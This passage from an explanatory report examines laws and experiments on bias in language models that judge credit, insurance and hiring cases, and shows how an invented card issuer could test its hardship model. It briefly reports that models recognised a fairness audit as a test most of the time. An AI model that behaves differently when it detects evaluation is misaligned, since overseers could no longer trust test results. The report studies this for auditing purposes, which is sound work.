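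A lawsuit may still change the timetable. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 Act, arguing among other things that it was unconstitutionally vague and burdened interstate commerce. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the Act "compels discrimination" and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

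On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) paused the case. Under its order, xAI has 28 days after final rules are adopted, including rules under a replacement law, to ask for an injunction, so the dispute could resume early in 2027. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot because the new law dropped the anti-discrimination duties they challenged. A new challenge would have to target the requirements for notices, records and human review.

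California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Employees who only click "accept" would probably not meet this test. But the rules are based on California's privacy law, which exempts personal data that federal financial-privacy law already covers, so they don't apply to most of a card issuer's customer files.

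### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer than any of these US laws to requiring a bias check. It classes as high-risk both systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The provider of such a system must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to reduce them, test the system and document the results. A bank or insurer that uses the system must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

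Providers of credit and insurance systems assess their own compliance, so a system can satisfy the Act even if nobody outside the company that built it has tested it.

A company can also become a provider without meaning to. If it uses a general-purpose language model to judge creditworthiness, it has changed the model's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The model's original developer does not have to do the company's testing, though it may have to supply information.

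These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027, sixteen months later.

The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market by the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. A credit score that a bank launches in November 2027 could run for years without meeting requirements that apply to an identical score launched two months later. The Act treats a change as significant if it alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment. Replacing the language model behind a service could well count as significant, but a new screen layout would not. A company that wants to rely on the exemption will need to know which version it was using on 2 December 2027.

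Discrimination law still applies during the postponement. EU directives already forbid indirect discrimination (close to what US lawyers call disparate impact) by race or sex in the supply of goods and services. A European lender with an unexplained gap in outcomes between ethnic groups therefore faces a legal risk that the CFPB has removed from the equivalent US federal rule.

### Insurance supervisors

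Of all US businesses, insurers face the clearest expectation from regulators to look for bias. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, issued a model bulletin in 2023 that many states have adopted. Regulators in those states expect insurers to have a written programme for their AI systems, including those they buy, with testing for errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination.

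New York went further in a 2024 circular letter on insurance underwriting and pricing. The state expects insurers to assess whether their models disproportionately affect protected groups and, if so, to look for a less discriminatory alternative. The effects test that the CFPB has just removed from its credit rules involved much the same inquiry.

A separate Colorado statute bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through their use of algorithms and outside consumer data. Insurers subject to that statute count as complying with Senate Bill 26-189 in their insurance business.

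### The card issuer's position

Suppose the invented card issuer is a US bank with more than $30 billion in assets, customers in every state and a branch in the EU. Its approval rates for hardship requests still differ by seven percentage points between groups A and B.

Some of these laws were written with new loans in mind, so they may not cover hardship relief. Regulation B does cover it, because it applies to every aspect of a customer's dealings over existing credit. Colorado's law very probably does too. It mentions the "servicing" of credit, and the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes instalment payment plans among financial services. Coverage under EU law is less certain. A model that estimates whether a customer can resume full payments is arguably evaluating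 creditworthiness, but one that only checks whether she has lost her job may not be.

| Regime | Does it cover the hardship model? | What the issuer must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (SR 26-2) | No, because a language model is generative AI | Choose its own controls | April 2026 |
| Federal credit law (Regulation B) | Yes | Avoid intentional discrimination; no test required | 21 July 2026 |
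| Federal housing law | No, because card debt is not a home loan | Nothing for this tool | Already in force |
| State credit-discrimination laws | In many states | Be able to justify the seven-point gap where disparate impact is unlawful | Already in force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Very probably | Give notices, keep records, offer correction and human review; no bias test required | 1 January 2027 |
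| California automated-decision rules | Probably not, because of the financial-data exemption | Confirm that the exemption applies | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, if the model evaluates creditworthiness | Examine data for bias, test, document and assess effects on rights | 2 December 2027, or after a later significant change for an existing system |
| Insurance supervisors' rules | No | Nothing for this tool | Already in force |

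SR 26-2 covers the issuer's fraud and marketing scores if they are conventional statistical models, and the supplier's unannounced update to the fraud score is a good reason to validate it again. Colorado exempts fraud prevention and marketing. The summariser is the least regulated of the four tools, although it ranked first for testing. SR 26-2 excludes it because it is generative AI, and Colorado excludes it if it only summarises. Colorado's record-keeping rule may still affect it indirectly, because the issuer deletes each summary when a case closes and would struggle to prove what its staff had in front of them when they agreed with the hardship model.

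## What experiments show about bias in models that judge customers

Most of the laws that cover the card issuer leave it to decide which biases to look for, and published experiments are a sensible place to start. Most of these experiments are paired tests, in which researchers submit two cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compare the results. Several use mortgage applications, because US lenders must report them and the records are public.

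### Mortgage applications with the race changed

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of three credit scores (640, 715 and 790) and two race labels (Black and white). They asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

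According to the August 2025 revision of the paper, GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving 96% of the white applicants and 87% of the Black applicants. The gap, 8.5 percentage points before rounding, was about as large as the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The model also quoted Black applicants interest rates averaging 0.35 percentage points higher.

Both gaps were larger for riskier loans. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap grew to 13.3 points and the interest gap to 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, that interest gap would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 more over 30 years. If hardship requests follow the same pattern, the average gap across all of a card issuer's customers would understate the gap among those requesting hardship help, who are already in financial trouble.

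The researchers gave the same applications to seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight models quoted Black applicants higher interest rates, but their approval rates varied widely. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black ones, while GPT-4 approved 87% of each. One of Meta's Llama 3 models approved every applicant, so its bias appeared only in the interest rates. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all the white applicants but only 74% of the Black ones, and its responses often included objections to the mention of race. A company that counted only completed decisions would miss this gap in usable answers.

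The researchers ran the main tests in April 2024, and the developers have since replaced all eight models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that stating the applicant's race is also unrealistic. When they replaced the label with names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and its interest-rate gap to 0.10 points. When they varied the applicant's city instead, the interest-rate gap was 0.06 points and they could not detect an approval gap.

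They also checked whether the higher rates reflected higher risk, using 1,000 approved loans with known repayment records. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. Yet when the prompt stated the borrower's race, GPT-4 Turbo charged Black borrowers 0.43 points more than white borrowers with similar credit scores and debts. The researchers conclude that the penalty is unlikely to maximise profit. They may well be right, but the repayment evidence is thin, because the difference in late payment has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

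### Does telling a model to be fair work?

Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest gap fell by about 60%, to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. They tested both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with the applicant's race stated, so the results don't show whether an instruction would stop a model from reacting to names or cities.

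Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, warn against relying on such instructions. They tested five open models from 2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. A short prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race, and a fuller one added income, age, debts and loan details. A further version replaced the applicant's race with their university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students are Black. The table shows how much more each model charged the Black applicant, or the Howard graduate, in hundredths of a percentage point.

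| Model | Short prompt, race stated | Fuller prompt, race stated | Fuller prompt, university named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

With the short prompt, Command R charged Black applicants almost a full percentage point less than white ones. With the fuller prompt it charged them more. Extra information nearly eliminated the gap in the smaller Llama model but more than doubled it in the larger one. Even a single model could lean both ways. On the short prompt, Mistral quoted higher rates to Black applicants with poor credit but was also more confident about approving their loans. (The university results need some caution, because nearly all Brigham Young students are Mormon, and a model may react to religion as well as race.)

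The role assigned to the model also mattered. When Cook and Kazinnik told Mistral it was a white loan officer, it charged Black applicants 0.31 points more on the short prompt. When they told it it was a Black loan officer, it charged them 0.37 points less.

The researchers infer that bias is embedded so deeply that telling a model to be fair could mask it without removing it. They base this on measurements of activity inside the models and did not test such an instruction. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white", and identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to race. In Mistral, this pattern appeared early in processing when the task was to set an interest rate, and the name of a university also triggered it. Adjusting the models' internal activity to counteract the pattern reduced the gaps by about a third on average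 and by around 70% at best.

This conflicts less with the Bowen result than it seems to. A model can register an applicant's race internally and still give the same answer regardless of race, and only the answer affects the customer. If an instruction reliably equalised the answers, the remaining internal pattern would hardly matter. But an instruction that works with one model and prompt may fail with another, and two other experiments support this concern more directly.

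*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers submitted each application twice, once with the neighbourhood's own income level and minority share, and once with the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications with the original figures and 34.0% with those of the matched white neighbourhoods.

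They also tried telling the model to make fair and lawful decisions, to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up, or to act as a fair-lending examiner. None of the three instructions reduced the gaps consistently, and in some cases the gaps widened.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had leading commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, screen job candidates. Simple anti-bias prompts had worked in earlier, plainer tests, but they stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups.

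The realism of the prompt therefore probably explains part of the disagreement. Bowen and colleagues used a short list of loan details, which resembles the plain tests in which instructions tend to work. The choice of model may explain more of it, since the small models in the neighbourhood study may follow instructions less reliably than GPT-4 Turbo did. Nobody has run all the instructions on all the models, so it is hard to tell how much each factor matters. Adding a fairness instruction to the hardship model takes almost no effort and may help, but the card issuer can't count on any benefit until it has measured one with its own prompt and real letters.

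### Gender and insurance claims

Huang, Shamim and colleagues, in *Beyond the Binary*, asked six models to assess 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph of the accident. Every claim had four versions, in which the claimant was James (male), Mary (female), Alex (non-binary) or Taylor (gender not specified). They also varied whether the input included the name and whether it included a written description of the accident. This produced 133,248 evaluations of whether the claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay.

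Of 432 comparisons between genders, nine showed a statistically significant difference, and seven of those came from GPT-4o. When the name was included, GPT-4o generally awarded the most to claimants whose gender was not specified, with significant gaps of $142 to $288. Without the name, those gaps disappeared, but GPT-4o awarded non-binary claimants $236 more than men. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced one significant difference, and Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced none.

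Only one of the nine differences was between men and women. GPT-4o awarded men $128 more than women when given the name but no description of the accident. A test that compared only men and women, with all the information present, would have found no difference in any of the six models. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend testing every value a company's gender field allows and every combination of information its staff might supply.

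That is good advice, but their explanation of the gaps is less certain. Each gender had only one name, so GPT-4o may have been reacting to "Taylor" and not to the unspecified gender. Those gaps disappeared without the name, which fits this reading. Using many names for each gender would help separate the two explanations.

### Models that favour women and minorities

Several experiments have found bias in the opposite direction from the mortgage studies. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in 24 situations. The person chosen received something good, such as a mortgage, a tenancy or a promotion, in half the situations, and suffered something bad, such as an eviction or a layoff, in the rest. Each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped, so differences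 in their quality can't explain the results.

The models chose the woman in 56.4% of the favourable cases. When Rozado removed the gender field but left the names, the figure fell only to 54.1%. In the unfavourable cases the models chose almost evenly, picking the man 51.3% of the time. Ethnicity had a tiny effect on favourable choices, which disappeared when he removed the ethnicity field.

The order of the documents mattered slightly more than gender. In the favourable gender cases, the models chose the person listed first 57.2% of the time. Order is not a good reason to grant a mortgage, but it affects customers only if a company has a model compare them side by side. Lenders usually judge applicants one at a time, and Rozado cites earlier work in which models came closer to treating men and women equally when they judged people individually. Language models wrote all the documents, so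 these may lack the small differences in how real men and women describe themselves.

Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton business school and his colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on job candidates' résumés and interview transcripts, changing only names and pronouns. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the models rated women and people of colour slightly above white men, often by only a few percentage points. The difference persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or removed the transcripts. It may result from developers overcorrecting for bias during training. The study covered job candidates rather than customers, and the article advises separate audits for uses such as customer service and credit.

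*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) suggests that the age of the model is part of the explanation. It compares 14 models, each tested on more than 24,000 pairs of job applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, called back white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. OpenAI's models favoured white candidates in 2023, slightly favoured Black candidates in 2024, and showed no detectable gap in 2026.

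Some models from 2024 onwards favour minorities, but GPT-4 Turbo, also from 2024, penalised Black-sounding names on mortgage applications. Bias evidently depends on the task, and it also varies between models given the same task. In the loan-approval test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), five models favoured women, while two, Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B, favoured applicants from ethnic minorities.

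A company can't rely on one of these biases to offset another. A white man who is denied a loan because of his name has suffered disparate treatment, just as a Black woman would have. The bias also might not favour the customers whom the company's other practices harm.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* looked for influences that models did not mention in their written reasoning. Besides race and sex, it found that an applicant's language proficiency affected decisions by both Gemma models tested and by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that a formal tone affected decisions by both Gemma models. This may be the most relevant finding for the card issuer, because its customers write their own letters. A reviewer who reads only the model's reasoning could miss that a decision depended on how well the customer wrote.

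### Tests on models from 2026

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) is the most thorough test of recent models. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to three commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The applications differed only in the person's name. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants.

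None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated candidates with Black-sounding names about 0.05 points higher, but this difference was not significant after the correction. Shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

Finding no bias is informative only if the test could have detected it, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It measured a large planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect the smallest ones. For lending, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one an earlier study reported in decisions about charitable aid.

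These results are encouraging, especially compared with the mortgage results from 2024, but they are narrow. Names were the only signal, each subject had just 12 basic applications, and the models mostly ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. None of the applications resembled a rambling letter from someone who has just lost her job.

The models also usually recognised the test. When the researchers showed them four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked the four applicants equally every time, but they also did so when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Still, a test this obvious can't show how a model would rank real customers, whose files are never identical.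 The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing stronger and weaker applications.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations and found that the choice of model and settings affected the responses far more than the patient's demographic group did. Depending on the configuration, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. The few racial differences that remained after statistical correction favoured Black patients, although part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. If customer decisions vary in the same way, a company's choice of supplier could change more outcomes than any group bias, and customers would not know why.

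### Bias in summaries

In all these experiments, a model gives a decision, a rating, a dose or an amount of money. None tests whether a model summarises two customers' cases differently because of who they are. Cook and Kazinnik argue that a summary or risk flag could carry bias into a human decision, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Published experiments therefore help least with the issuer's summariser, which ranked first for testing.

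The closest evidence is about the reasons models give for refusals. In the neighbourhood study, Mistral refused applications from minority and white neighbourhoods at almost the same rate. But when it refused both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the minority one, and the difference was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a customer needs to deal with each listed reason before reapplying. A model can therefore describe two customers differently while reaching the same decision about both, and that kind of difference would matter in a summary.

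In the insurance study, GPT-4o wrote the accident descriptions, and which gender gaps were significant depended on whether the assessing model received one. Five of the nine significant gaps appeared when the model received a name without a description, and two when it received both. One model's text may therefore change how another model treats a customer. But the researchers used the same description for all four genders, so they did not test whether GPT-4o would have described Mary's accident differently from James's.

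### The same case submitted twice

A model may answer the same question differently when asked again, but paired tests are usually interpreted as if it wouldn't. Bowen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo's least random setting but still warn that its answers are not perfectly reproducible. The overall pattern held when they repeated their main experiment three months later, but many individual answers can change even when the average stays stable. Young notes that earlier audits rarely measured this instability.

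If a model grants a request with probability *p* each time it receives it, the chance that two submissions get different answers is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That chance is about 10% for a request the model grants 95% of the time, and 42% for one it grants 70% of the time. Suppose the card issuer receives 1,000 requests a month that the model would each grant 70% of the time. The model would recommend refusing about 300 of them, but if those 300 customers sent the same letter again, it would recommend granting about 210 of their requests.

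A model's sensitivity to small changes in wording can also look like bias. Cook and Kazinnik found that, with the fuller prompt and race stated, Command R+ quoted different rates to the Black and white versions of 82 of the 197 applicants. They ran the models without random variation, so chance did not cause the differences, but changing any other word might have produced some of them too. A tester can check for this by changing an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby, and seeing how often the answer changes.

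### The same person refused everywhere

Researchers have also begun to measure how many people are rejected everywhere when organizations share a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures this by simulating employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If ten employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 6% (0.75 to the tenth power) would get no interview. If all ten used the same ranking, 75% would get none, and adding more employers would not reduce that share.

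Using different models from the same developer shut out somewhat more people than using models chosen at random, and so did using only the latest models. Both effects were fairly small compared with that of everyone using the same model. This suggests that a lender can avoid the worst of the problem with an ordinary model, as long as its competitors use different ones.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used real applications to employers that bought screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. It found 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. This sharing had a limited effect on applicants because very few of them applied to two employers with the same model.

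The study also measures repeated refusal by comparing the share of applicants whom every employer rejected with the share expected if the employers' decisions were unrelated. A higher observed share shows that the decisions are correlated, but they may still be right, because sound lenders deciding independently would also tend to refuse the same people, those who can't repay.

In Hedden and Raghavan's moral version of the objection, people whom a shared model excludes everywhere could reasonably reject the system if an inexpensive alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to others. Nobody seems to have measured whether such an alternative exists for credit. Hiring data may understate the risk for borrowers, who often try one lender after another. Hardship requests differ because a customer can ask for relief only from the companies she already owes. If she has cards from three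 issuers that use the same model, a single error in interpreting her letter could lead all three to deny her relief.

### From laboratory cases to live decisions

Paired tests isolate the effect of a name or label by keeping everything else in the two cases the same. Real groups of customers also differ in income, debts, health and writing style, and a model can produce very unequal results by responding to those differences alone. A model that passed every test with names could still refuse one group more often because people in that group send fewer documents. Whether those refusals were justified would depend on what the documents were for.

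The percentages also depend heavily on which cases the researchers chose. Real lenders had approved 92% of the applications in the Bowen sample and none of those in the neighbourhood study, so the two sets of gaps aren't directly comparable. Because the claims study has no correct amount for each claim, the study can show that GPT-4o treated claimants differently but not which of them it underpaid.

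These experiments also leave out the rest of the process, in which employees may correct a biased recommendation, ignore it or add a bias of their own. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf language model directly for underwriting, and Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that doing so is not standard practice.

Suppose names affected the invented card issuer's hardship model as much as they affected GPT-4 Turbo on mortgages, producing a gap of 1.3 percentage points. Among group B's 6,000 monthly requests, that gap would account for 78 refusals, less than a fifth of the 420 that the issuer needs to explain. The issuer can't learn what caused the rest from experiments on other companies' models.

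## Testing a model before its outputs reach customers

The card issuer should have tested its hardship model on hardship requests before launch. A model already in use can be tested in much the same way, but any bias harms customers while the tests run.

### Fixing the version, the groups and the signals

The tester first writes down the exact use, such as "recommends whether to grant or refuse lower payments to existing cardholders", and then holds constant everything that could change the model's answer, including the dated version of the model, the full instructions, the randomness setting, the documents that accompany each letter and any cut-off that turns a score into a recommendation. The results apply only to that combination. In Cook and Kazinnik's experiments, a fuller prompt reversed one model's racial gap, so rewording an instruction is reason enough to test again.

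Discrimination law determines which groups to test for, and the customers' letters determine which signals of membership reach the model. A name can signal race or sex, a mention of a pension signals age, and halting English may signal national origin. Names are the easiest to test because swapping them doesn't change the customer's need. A letter that mentions a wheelchair may also mention the cost of a carer, which should affect the decision, so the tester should add or remove the mention of the wheelchair and leave the costs unchanged. To test writing style, someone has to rewrite letters in halting English while keeping every fact, and a second person should check that no facts were lost.

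Names can also signal class. If the white names in a test are common among graduates and the Black names are common among poorer families, a gap in results could come from race, class or both. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names for each group, drawn from people with similar education, and by adding pairs of names from the same group. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a study of mortgage decisions by three open models, used 15 typically Black and 15 typically white names and compared names of the same race as a placebo. If a hardship model also favours professional-sounding white names over working-class white names, class explains at least part of the gap. The issuer would still have a problem, because a customer's need for help doesn't depend on class either.

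### A paired test with 1,000 letters

Suppose the issuer takes 1,000 past letters, removes identifying details and makes two versions of each, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B. It submits each version separately, in random order, with the instructions the model receives in daily use. The results below are invented.

| | Model grants B version | Model refuses B version |
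|---|---|---|
| Model grants A version | 640 | 48 |
| Model refuses A version | 22 | 290 |

The model grants 68.8% of the A versions and 66.2% of the B versions, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. The 930 pairs with matching answers contain no information about which group it favours. If names made no difference, the other 70 pairs would split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for paired pass-or-fail results, measures how far the split is from even:

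(48 − 22)² / (48 + 22) = 676 / 70 = 9.66.

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large in about 2 of 1,000 tests (*p* ≈ 0.002). The size of the gap is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 4.2 points.

Tripathy and Buckmann got a clean result when they gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model treated the two applications differently in only 22 pairs, approving only the one with the white name in 12 and only the one with the Black name in 10 (*p* = 0.83). By the same arithmetic, its true gap in approval rates on such applications probably lies between half a percentage point in favour of Black names and three-quarters of a point in favour of white ones.

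The number of pairs needed depends on two quantities: *d*, the gap that the tester wants to be able to find, and *q*, the share of pairs in which the two answers differ. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is

*n* = [1.96√*q* + 0.84√(*q* − *d*²)]² / *d*².

With *q* at 0.07 and *d* at 0.026, the test needs about 810 pairs, so the issuer's 1,000 were enough. A test with 200 pairs would have had only a 28% chance of finding the gap. Finding a gap of 1.3 points, the size Bowen and colleagues found using names on mortgage applications, would take about 3,250 pairs at the same rate of disagreement.

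The choice of letters matters as much as their number. A model may grant the strongest requests and refuse the weakest whatever the name, so a test of only easy cases will find no gap, and a test of only borderline letters will overstate the gap that customers experience. A random sample of past requests avoids both errors. The tester can add extra borderline letters as long as the final calculation weights them by their share of real requests. Real letters also look less like a fairness test than the tidy applications that models classified as tests in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment.

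### Repeated runs and multiple comparisons

A model can get nearly the same total score when a test is repeated, even if many of its individual answers change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

Running each letter several times gives a better estimate of how the model treats that letter. But a hundred letters run ten times each are not equivalent to 1,000 separate pairs, because a peculiarity in one letter appears in all ten of its runs. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), a protocol for testing automated evaluators, requires the analysis to allow for this clustering. The issuer has plenty of letters, so it would do better to test more of them once each.

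Repeating runs matters more when the tester has only a few prompts. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that language models recommend, calculates that five runs per condition on one prompt have only a 15% to 23% chance of detecting even a large difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example of comparing two systems' average scores when those scores typically vary by 1.5 percentage points between runs. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference then takes nine runs of each system, and a 95% chance takes 15.

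Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent comparisons, each carrying a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. The Holm correction reduces this risk by comparing the smallest *p*-value with a tenth of the usual limit, the next smallest with a ninth, and so on. The issuer's result would still be significant, since its *p*-value of 0.002 is below 0.005.

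### Pass and stop rules

The issuer should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. A team that has promised a launch date can easily persuade itself that 2.6 points is tolerable, or that the 48 letters were unusual. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* counts a difference as a finding only if its confidence interval excludes zero, it is large enough to matter in practice, and the tester fixed the procedure in advance. The following rules for the invented issuer use those conditions and treat one percentage point as the smallest gap that matters.

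| Result of the paired test | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Interval excludes zero and the gap is at least one point | Fail | Do not launch; suspend refusals if the model is in use |
| Whole interval lies within one point of zero | Pass | Go on to past cases |
| Anything else | Inconclusive | Test a further batch, of a size set in advance |

The hardship model fails. Under the last row, the issuer cannot treat a small test that found no bias as proof of fairness. The row must also set the size of the extra batch in advance, because a tester who keeps adding letters until the result is favorable will eventually get that result.

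It takes more evidence to pass a model than to fail one. If the model had no gap but still answered 7% of pairs differently, the issuer would need about 7,400 pairs for an 80% chance of passing. With Gemma's disagreement rate of about 1.5%, it would need about 1,600. A model that gives steadier answers therefore needs fewer pairs to pass, and it also treats customers less arbitrarily.

Some results should stop a test immediately, however good the averages are. The issuer might list these results, such as a recommendation that cites a customer's religion or a summary that includes a debt the customer doesn't owe.

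### Past cases, cut-offs and staff

If the model passes, the issuer can run it on past requests and store its answers where no employee or customer sees them. Each file must contain only what it contained on the day of the original decision. A later note saying that the customer caught up on her payments would show the model how the case turned out.

The silent run shows how often the model would grant requests from each group. To count its mistakes, the issuer also needs correct answers, and it can't rely on old decisions for these because they may be biased. Two experienced employees can decide a random sample without seeing the names or the old decisions, and a third can settle disagreements. This is slow, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If the panel would grant 300 requests from each group and the model wrongly refuses about 10% of them, the difference between the groups'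 wrongful refusal rates has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points.

Cut-offs can magnify a small bias. Suppose a model scores need from 0 to 100 and subtracts one point for a group B name. If 5% of group B's customers would otherwise score exactly at the cut-off, all of them would lose their relief. Hardly anyone would lose it if few customers scored near the cut-off. The issuer should test with the cut-off it will use and repeat the test if that cut-off changes.

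The summariser needs a paired test too. The issuer can give it both versions of each letter and have a checker who can't see the names mark whether each summary includes the lost income, the medical bills and the number of dependants. The issuer can then do the McNemar calculation for each fact, using the number of pairs in which only the A summary included it and the number in which only the B summary did.

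Finally, to test whether employees introduce a disparity of their own, the issuer can randomly assign test cases, each with the model's summary and recommendation, to the employees who make the decisions. The two versions of a case should go to different employees, since one person would recognise the letter. Because some employees are stricter than others, this stage needs more cases than a test of the model alone.

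### The approval ratio and the four-fifths rule

The issuer already has a month of real decisions, so it can compare outcomes as well as paired letters. Its approval ratio of 63/70, or 0.90, passes the four-fifths rule. Before a launch, the same calculation can be done on a silent run.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, the issuer divides it by its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap would vary by luck. With 14,000 requests from group A, 6,000 from group B and an overall approval rate of 67.9%, the standard error is

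√[0.679 × 0.321 × (1/14,000 + 1/6,000)] = 0.0072.

The gap of 0.07 is about 9.7 standard errors, and luck rarely produces more than two.

The ratio and the standard error lead to different conclusions because the ratio measures the size of a gap regardless of the number of customers, while the standard error shows how sure the issuer can be that a gap exists. Suppose a small lender approves seven of ten applicants from one group and five of ten from another. The ratio is 0.71, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, but the gap is less than one standard error. Ferrara argues that fixed thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones, and proposes tests that adapt to group size and report the smallest gap they could have detected.

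The ratio also changes if the company compares refusals instead of approvals. If a company approves 99% of one group and 96% of another, the approval ratio is 0.97, which is close to equal, but the second group is four times as likely to be refused. The issuer refuses 37% of group B and 30% of the other group, so group B's refusal rate is 23% higher. Someone refused hardship help can lose their home, so comparing refusal rates is at least as useful as comparing approval rates.

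The four-fifths rule is also losing its official standing. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the federal employment regulator has approved a final rule withdrawing the 1978 guidelines that contain it. According to the National Law Review, the regulator said the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection regulator, lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect methodologies" in its *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It also lists Fisher's exact test, an ordinary significance test, so replacing the ratio with better statistics would not satisfy the agency. These changes do not affect the arithmetic, and the hiring guidelines never governed card issuers.

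### Why the gaps are seven points and 2.6 points

The paired test found a gap of 2.6 points between the groups, while the gap in real decisions is seven points. Both figures can be correct, because the groups also differ in other ways that affect real decisions, and the paired test removes those differences.

Suppose the issuer grants 80% of requests that include proof of lost income and 40% of those that don't. If 75% of group A's requests include proof, its approval rate is 70%. If only 64% of group B's do, its rate would be 65.6% without any penalty for names, and the 2.6-point penalty lowers it to 63%. In this invented case, the difference in documents accounts for 4.4 points of the 7-point gap. The penalty for names accounts for the other 2.6 points, or about 156 of the 420 extra refusals a month.

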